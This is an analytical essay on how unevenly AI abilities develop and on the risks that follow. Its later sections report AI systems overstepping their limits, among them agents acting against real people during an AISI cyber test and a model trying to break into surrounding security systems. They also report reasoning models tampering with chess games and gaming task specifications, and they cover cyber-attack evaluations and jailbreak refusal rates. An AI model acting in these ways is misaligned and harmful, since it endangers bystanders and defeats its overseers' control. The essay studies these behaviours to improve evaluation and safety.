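Deep Blue proved Hofstadter wrong. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two Kasparov matches, Davis points out that Deep Blue couldn't even answer whether a bishop on a black square might ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won the first match by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak, which Deep Blue couldn't do. Kasparov lost the rematch, but Davis had allowed for that possibility, and argued that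 anyone who can reason this way remains far more adaptable than a program that can't.

"I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter said in 1996, according to The Spokesman-Review. He compared Deep Blue to a machine that flies without flapping its wings, and said that music and literature were different because they needed a soul. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* also quotes him dismissing Deep Blue's success because it explained nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard.

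Hofstadter sounded very different after GPT-4 came out. In *Doug Hofstadter*, he told Kim that he had expected machines to need hundreds of years to approach the human mind, and that his core beliefs were now collapsing. He listed Deep Blue's win among the causes, along with Go, translation and poetry. He had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false because n = 1 gives 4, but he gave more weight to how quickly such nonsense was becoming rarer.

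Hofstadter used the same chess match as evidence for two different conclusions, which isn't necessarily inconsistent. One victory by a specialized machine showed mainly that chess was a bad test of general intelligence. A run of successes in very different fields is stronger evidence, especially once a single language model could translate, answer questions and write verse.

### The first-step fallacy

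*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) discusses the "first-step fallacy", the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's name for the assumption that any improvement on one task is progress toward general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

Early successes can also mislead even when the approach is right. Bar-Hillel observed that machine translation researchers solved many problems in their first year and thought a working system was near, but those problems were the easiest ones. If a project consists of 90 problems that take a month each and ten that take ten years each, researchers who have solved the easiest 90% of the problems have done only 7% of the work.

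Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people hailed as steps toward general AI: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's GPT-3. The claim has held up better for GPT-3 than for Deep Blue. Deep Blue's special chips and handwritten evaluation function were of little use outside chess, but GPT-3's basic method, training a large network to predict text, carried over to models that write programs and solve research-level mathematics problems. Still, nobody has shown that this method leads all the way to general intelligence. Mitchell warns that success on one task isn't necessarily progress toward general AI, though it can be. Forecasters can learn more by checking whether a method also works on tasks its designers didn't have in mind.

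### Dreyfus's limit

In a 1965 paper, Hubert Dreyfus rightly attacked the forecasts of the 1950s, but he also drew a bold inference from the field's failures. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas. Programs did well at mechanical association, such as looking up words, and at simple formal tasks, such as checkers. He expected only limited success in complex formal tasks, such as chess and Go, and none in informal ones, such as using ordinary language. He concluded that the field's recent difficulties suggested that "the boundary is near", and that going beyond it would require something other than digital computers.

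Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later MacHack VI, by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, became the first program to compete against people in a tournament. It earned a 1400 rating, the level of a good high-school player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. It also beat Dreyfus, though Greenblatt said Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player, according to the anthropology blog CASTAC.

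Dreyfus's argument was better than this episode suggests. Programmers never got handwritten rules to work for natural language, and modern neural networks rely on learned patterns, which is closer to what he thought intelligence required. But these networks run on digital computers, so he was wrong to treat a real weakness in the methods of his time as a limit of the machines.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar mistake about chess over a much shorter period. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that after Kasparov's victory in 1996 he told his students computers would need many years to challenge the best players, but it took them fifteen months.

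Forecasters did better once they had a series of measurements. At a computer chess championship in 1982, experts' guesses for when a program would become world champion ranged from five years to never, but the most common was around 2000. Over four decades, the best programs gained roughly 40 Elo points a year and the best people about 2. When MacHack VI earned its 1400 rating in 1967, the strongest players were about 1,300 points ahead. At a net gain of 38 points a year, programs would have caught up after 34 years, in 2001. Nobody knew that rate in 1967, so this calculation relies on hindsight, but it shows that a steady trend can be much more informative than a single win or loss.

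### Would creative work be safe?

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over 702 occupations, and put 47% of US employment at high risk. They and other experts first labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model then used the abilities each occupation required to estimate its probability of automation. In his slides on the work, Osborne names three obstacles to automation: social intelligence, creativity, and perception with manipulation.

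A follow-up study applied the approach to creative work. It classed 21% of US employment as highly creative and put 86% of that group at low or no risk of automation, Fortune (2015) reported. Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne reasoned that machines do best when people can specify a problem in advance and measure performance easily. Most creative work doesn't meet these conditions, since the final form of the product is open.

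Within a decade, image generators and chatbots were producing pictures and poems that many people took for human work. The premise about measurement was reasonable, but developers never had to specify what makes a picture good, because a program can measure how well an image generator estimates noise. Frey and Osborne couldn't have learned this from their statistical model, which generalized from the judgments they gave it.

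In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) recall that they had expected creative tasks to stay difficult "in the absence of major unforeseen leaps". This condition protects the forecast from refutation but makes it much less useful, because the main uncertainty was whether a leap would come. They had also listed fashion models among the jobs at risk, and digital ones did become common.

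They were wrong about what machines could make, but their original forecast was about whole jobs and may still prove right. An illustrator's job also includes working out what a client wants, revising the work and taking responsibility for it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* summarizes their newer view that creative jobs remain less prone to automation but may bring more competition and lower wages.

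### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The table gives the dates by which the median respondent thought some of these milestones had a 50% chance of being reached.

| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | about 2022 | Not reached by then |
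| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| Produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 | late 2020s | Hard to judge, but AI songs already have millions of streams |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | No clear case yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 papers, where the best person had 90 |

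DeepSeek published its Putnam result in November 2025, about 25 years ahead of the forecast. The researchers were too optimistic about laundry and far too pessimistic about competition mathematics, as Moravec would have expected. No single correction would have fixed both forecasts. Adding a few decades to every prediction, as Simon and Newell's experience might suggest, would have made the mathematics forecast even worse.

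The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the evidence does. Mitchell cites surveys from 2016 and 2018 whose median forecasts for human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2060. But Grace's respondents answered two closely related questions very differently. They expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people in about 45 years, but expected all occupations to be fully automatable only in about 120. Since occupations consist of tasks, it is hard to see why automating them would take another 75 years.

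### Puzzles designed to defeat machines

Most forecasts are about tasks that people happened to find interesting. The ARC-AGI tests allow a more systematic check because their designers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first set in 2019, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series.

Each puzzle in the first set shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple case, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorized facts shouldn't help much. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or make a rule depend on its context. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games, all of which people can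 solve. The games come without instructions, so the player must find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3 preview, December 2024) | about six months |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | about 3% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 14 months |
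| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026) | under six months |

The first row makes progress look more sudden than it was, because the puzzles had been public for about five years and o3 needed an enormous amount of computation to score 87.5%. AI systems beat the later tests much sooner after their release.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on the first set at its medium setting but only about 3% on the second, even though the two sets look alike and come from the same designers. Success on one test was therefore a poor guide to the next. The 3% was not a lasting limit either, as AI systems had surpassed it little more than a year later.

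Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model has in view as it works. These features can matter a great deal in a long game, where a model has to keep track of what it has tried. The Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. The higher score may be a better guide to what Astra can do as part of a product, provided that the features also help outside these games. Comparing 99.9% with March's 0.50% would mix an improvement in models with a change in the software around them.

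OpenAI describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent. When o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI set in 2024, Chollet explained why a high score isn't enough. He thinks general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A test contains only the tasks its designers thought of, so solving it can't show that no other such tasks exist. In September 2026, for instance, reading clocks was still easy for people and hard for AI.

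### Counting failures fairly

Chollet's criterion suggests what forecasters should measure. They often count how many known failures have disappeared, but they also need to know how quickly people find new ones. If both rates are steady, the number of known failures at any time is roughly

failures found per year × average years until a fix

If researchers find ten elementary failures a year and each lasts two years, about 20 known failures will be unfixed at any time. If researchers later find 40 a year and companies fix each one in six months, the number will still be about 20. The list would be as long as ever even though fixes came four times as fast, so a skeptic and an optimist could both cite accurate facts.

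The effort needed to find a new failure is more informative than the number of failures already known. If models are becoming more general, researchers should have to search longer and use stranger tasks to find one. ARC-AGI gives mixed evidence. Its designers had to switch from static puzzles to interactive games, but they still found games that people could solve and on which the best model scored less than 1%.

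Famous failures are a bad sample for estimating either rate. An error usually becomes famous because it is funny and anyone can reproduce it, as with miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Companies then have a strong reason to fix it. If companies fixed nine of ten famous failures within a year but only 30 of 90 others, the famous cases would suggest a 90% repair rate, while the true rate would be 39%. The bias can also run the other way, when critics keep repeating the few errors that survive and forget those that disappeared. Forecasters can avoid both problems by choosing a list of failures in advance and retesting all of them later with new examples.

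Famous forecasts are a biased sample too. Writers still quote Simon and Newell's prediction because it was so wrong, but hardly anyone remembers that the most common expert forecast in 1982 was off by only about three years.

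## Does unevenness make AI systems less dangerous?

Some people find the errors of AI systems reassuring. Doing serious harm usually takes a long series of steps, and the plan fails if any essential step fails. A system with gaps in its abilities will get stuck or need help from a person, who may refuse.

### The weakest step

Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and a system succeeds at each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The whole plan then succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If the system succeeds at one of the steps only 20% of the time, the plan succeeds about 13% of the time (0.95^9 × 0.2). Perfecting the other nine steps would raise that only to 20%, so improving at them adds little danger while the weakness remains.

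But this calculation gives the system one try at each step and no help. The table shows what happens if we relax that.

| At the weak step | Chance of passing it | Chance the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 20% | 13% |
| Five independent tries | 67% | 42% |
| Ten independent tries | 89% | 56% |
| A tool or person that succeeds 95% of the time | 95% | 60% |

As with the car wash question, retries help only if the failure is occasional, and each failure must also do little to jeopardize the plan. If each failed try carries a 30% chance that a defender notices and stops the attempt, even unlimited retries get the system past the weak step only 45% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds 29% of the time. Gaps in ability therefore protect people best when someone is monitoring for failed attempts.

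Needing a person's help limits what an AI system can do on its own, but it offers no protection if that person is a criminal willing to do the step the system can't.

### One strength can be enough

Some harms depend mainly on one kind of skill, which a system can acquire before it has common sense. Cyberattacks were the clearest example in 2026. They mostly involve reading and writing code, which language models do well, and a program can often check whether a step has worked.

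The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16, ahead of GPT-5.4. On ClockBench, which tests clock reading, GPT-5.4 had the best score at the time and Opus 4.6 came last of fifteen models. Someone who compared the two by their clock reading would have wrongly picked GPT-5.4 as the more dangerous attacker.

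By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, doubling the completion rate would have required raising the success rate per step only from 96.3% to 98.4%. Small gains in reliability can therefore have a large effect on long plans, just as weaknesses can.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

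On September 1, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI was judging its own model, but it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, so the judgment was more than advertising.

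In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) added independent evidence from a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In mid-November, GPT-6 Astra still played chess at the level of a decent club player and occasionally proposed illegal moves.

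AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team was responding to the attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

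AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It is a less accurate description of the danger to a real company, because the test was easier than a real attack: the models had a head start and faced no defenders.

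Astra's abilities are uneven even within cybersecurity. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a testing company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed the other 62%. This is only slightly reassuring, because an attacker can choose among many targets and needs only one that the model can break into.

For someone who wants to misuse a public model, the step most likely to fail may be getting it to cooperate. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten such tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors use and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts, which makes repeated attempts harder. These measures don't apply to open models,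 which people can download and modify. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because they have recently been four to six months behind the best closed ones.

### Skill without judgment

Morris and colleagues, whose jaggedness index appeared earlier, think that unevenness could increase some risks and reduce others. They describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend, in which a system has superhuman skill in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. It might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, which would make accidents and misuse more likely. But a very uneven system may be unable to carry out a complicated plan across several fields without people, so they think it is arguably less likely to escape human control than a system with more even abilities.

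They also treat a rising capability floor (the level a system reaches on its weakest tasks) as a warning sign, because complicated harmful plans combine several skills. In the ten-step example, raising the weak step from 20% to 50% raises the plan's chance of success from 13% to 32%. If they are right, a model that becomes more even may also become more dangerous. But Morris and colleagues suggest that sharply diverging abilities could also be an early sign of danger. Researchers would need data linking these changes to actual harm to tell which ones matter. The paper offers hypotheses rather than measurements, and calls for research to collect such data.

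AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that during one of its cyber tests, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, although this was not part of their task. It was one of several such incidents in the industry. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

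The incident fits the Golem Problem. But an agent can exceed its task because it misjudges the limits or because it disregards them, and only the first is a gap in ability. OpenAI's tests suggest that such behavior doesn't simply increase with skill. In a simulation based on an earlier incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests to break into surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra, the more skilled attacker, never did. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself in one kind of setting, and a model that stays within limits there may not do so elsewhere.

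### Cheating at chess

According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), Palisade Research found in 2025 that some reasoning models tampered with the game when they faced a stronger chess engine. The models' weakness at chess didn't prevent this, because tampering takes computer skills, not chess skill. The weakness may even have encouraged it, since a model that could beat the engine would have had no need to cheat. Cheating at chess hurts nobody, but the same behavior could do real damage if the model were managing a company's accounts or testing another system for safety.

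Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied this kind of behavior in eight settings. In one, a model working in sales can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested exploited such flaws in most of the settings. Explicitly telling models not to exploit a particular flaw reduced the behavior substantially but didn't eliminate it.

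The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards answers a program can check. This training increased the rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170%, with much larger increases in coding tasks than in others. So the training behind many of the models' recent strengths also seems to make them more likely to cheat. Part of the increase may have come from greater ability. Before this training, some models were harmless because they made too little progress on the complicated tasks to exploit anything.

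Models that are good at a task still break its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's results for five models from 2026 in cyber tests. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack, broke the rules in 7.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the five. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1%.

### Reach and reliability

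METR's time horizons help forecasters distinguish what a model can sometimes do from what it does dependably. The 50% horizon is the length of task a model completes about half the time. The 80% horizon, about a fifth as long, is a better measure of its reliability.

Which horizon matters depends on the user. A company that wants to stop checking a model's work may need it to succeed at least 99% of the time. An attacker who loses little by failing can keep trying. If the model completes a task half the time and the attempts are independent, five attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. Frequent errors may therefore do little to deter criminals from using a model, even if they make it useless to an honest business.

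AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) applies the method to cyber tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded that trend. From METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year. If that rate and the ratio between the horizons both hold, models will complete a task 80% of the time about ten months after they first complete it half the time.

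Neither assumption is certain, and the cyber tests are becoming too easy to measure the newest models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of those six. AISI also limited how much text the models could process per task, because without the limit the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

A horizon also averages over many tasks, so it can hide the weak step that a particular plan depends on. A model with a long horizon may still be unable to read a clock, which takes a person a few seconds.

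### Could coding spikes speed up AI research?

A strength in programming could matter more than other strengths if it speeds up AI progress. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found machine-learning research was greatly slowed by the engineering needed to implement ideas. A model that is very good at code could reduce this delay even if its own research ideas were poor. It might also schedule experiments and use computing power more efficiently, allowing more research on the same machines.

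An argument similar to the weakest-step argument applies to the speed of research. If engineering takes 60% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its former time, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant engineering would make it only 2.5 times as fast, unless something also speeds up the remaining 40%. Researchers could gain more by choosing projects that need a lot of engineering and little else.

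Ethan Mollick argues that such bottlenecks exist in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025). His best example is a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable support, reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which are detailed surveys of medical evidence. This took two days, compared with about 12 years of work by traditional methods. But the system couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to deal with them. Other delays, such as the time needed to recruit and observe patients in a drug trial, don't depend on AI's ability.

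Mollick also explains why bottlenecks don't guarantee slow progress. Companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, and when they fix it, everything that depended on it can improve at once. In the ten-step example, raising the weak step's success rate from 20% to 95% raises the whole plan's from 13% to 60%, even if no other step improves. Someone who looked only at whether whole plans succeeded might see years of failure and then a sudden success.

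Many people expect automated AI research to fill the remaining gaps. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner grants that they might be right but doubts that this will happen smoothly. Some work has no clear measure of success to train on, and some depends on knowledge that is hard to put into a prompt, such as whom to ask when the official instructions are out of date. Other tasks involve opponents who are trying to fool the system, or physical tinkering in a laboratory. She suggests that teams of people and AI may remain important for a long time.

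Toner doesn't conclude that the future will be calm or safe. If abilities arrive in an uneven order, it matters a great deal whether cyber defense and safety research are among the early ones. She argues for working on them now instead of waiting for AI to become good at everything.

The newest evidence for faster research comes from Zero Energy. Help Net Security quotes AISI's finding that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Researchers do the same kinds of work, but an attacker on a network often learns quickly whether an idea worked, while testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks and a lot of computing power. The evidence for bottlenecks is older. Toner and Mollick wrote in late 2025, and GPT-4.1 is far behind current models, so some of the gaps they describe may have closed. Neither they nor Morris and colleagues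 measured how much AI speeds up AI research, so their disagreement with the optimists is still mostly about how research works.

### What evaluators should track

Two systems with the same overall success rate can differ in how close they are to being dangerous. Suppose each completes a ten-step plan 13% of the time. One succeeds at every step about 81% of the time, while the other succeeds at nine steps 95% of the time and at one step 20% of the time. If developers raise one step to 95%, the even system's overall rate rises only to about 15%, but the uneven system's rises to 60% if the step they improve is its weak one. Evaluators should therefore report where attempts fail as well as how many succeed, as AISI partly does by counting completed steps.

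Evaluations should also test whether someone could get around the weak step with more attempts, better tools or a skilled person's help. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, which may matter more for misuse than what they can do alone. The tests also need active defenders, because retries help much less when failures attract attention. AISI plans to run its next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should show whether gaining entry is still a weak step.

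Evaluators should separately measure how often a model exceeds its instructions, since neither its skill nor its mistakes predict this well. They should also track how long open models take to match each dangerous strength of closed models, because safeguards on the closed models can keep that strength out of general use only for that long.
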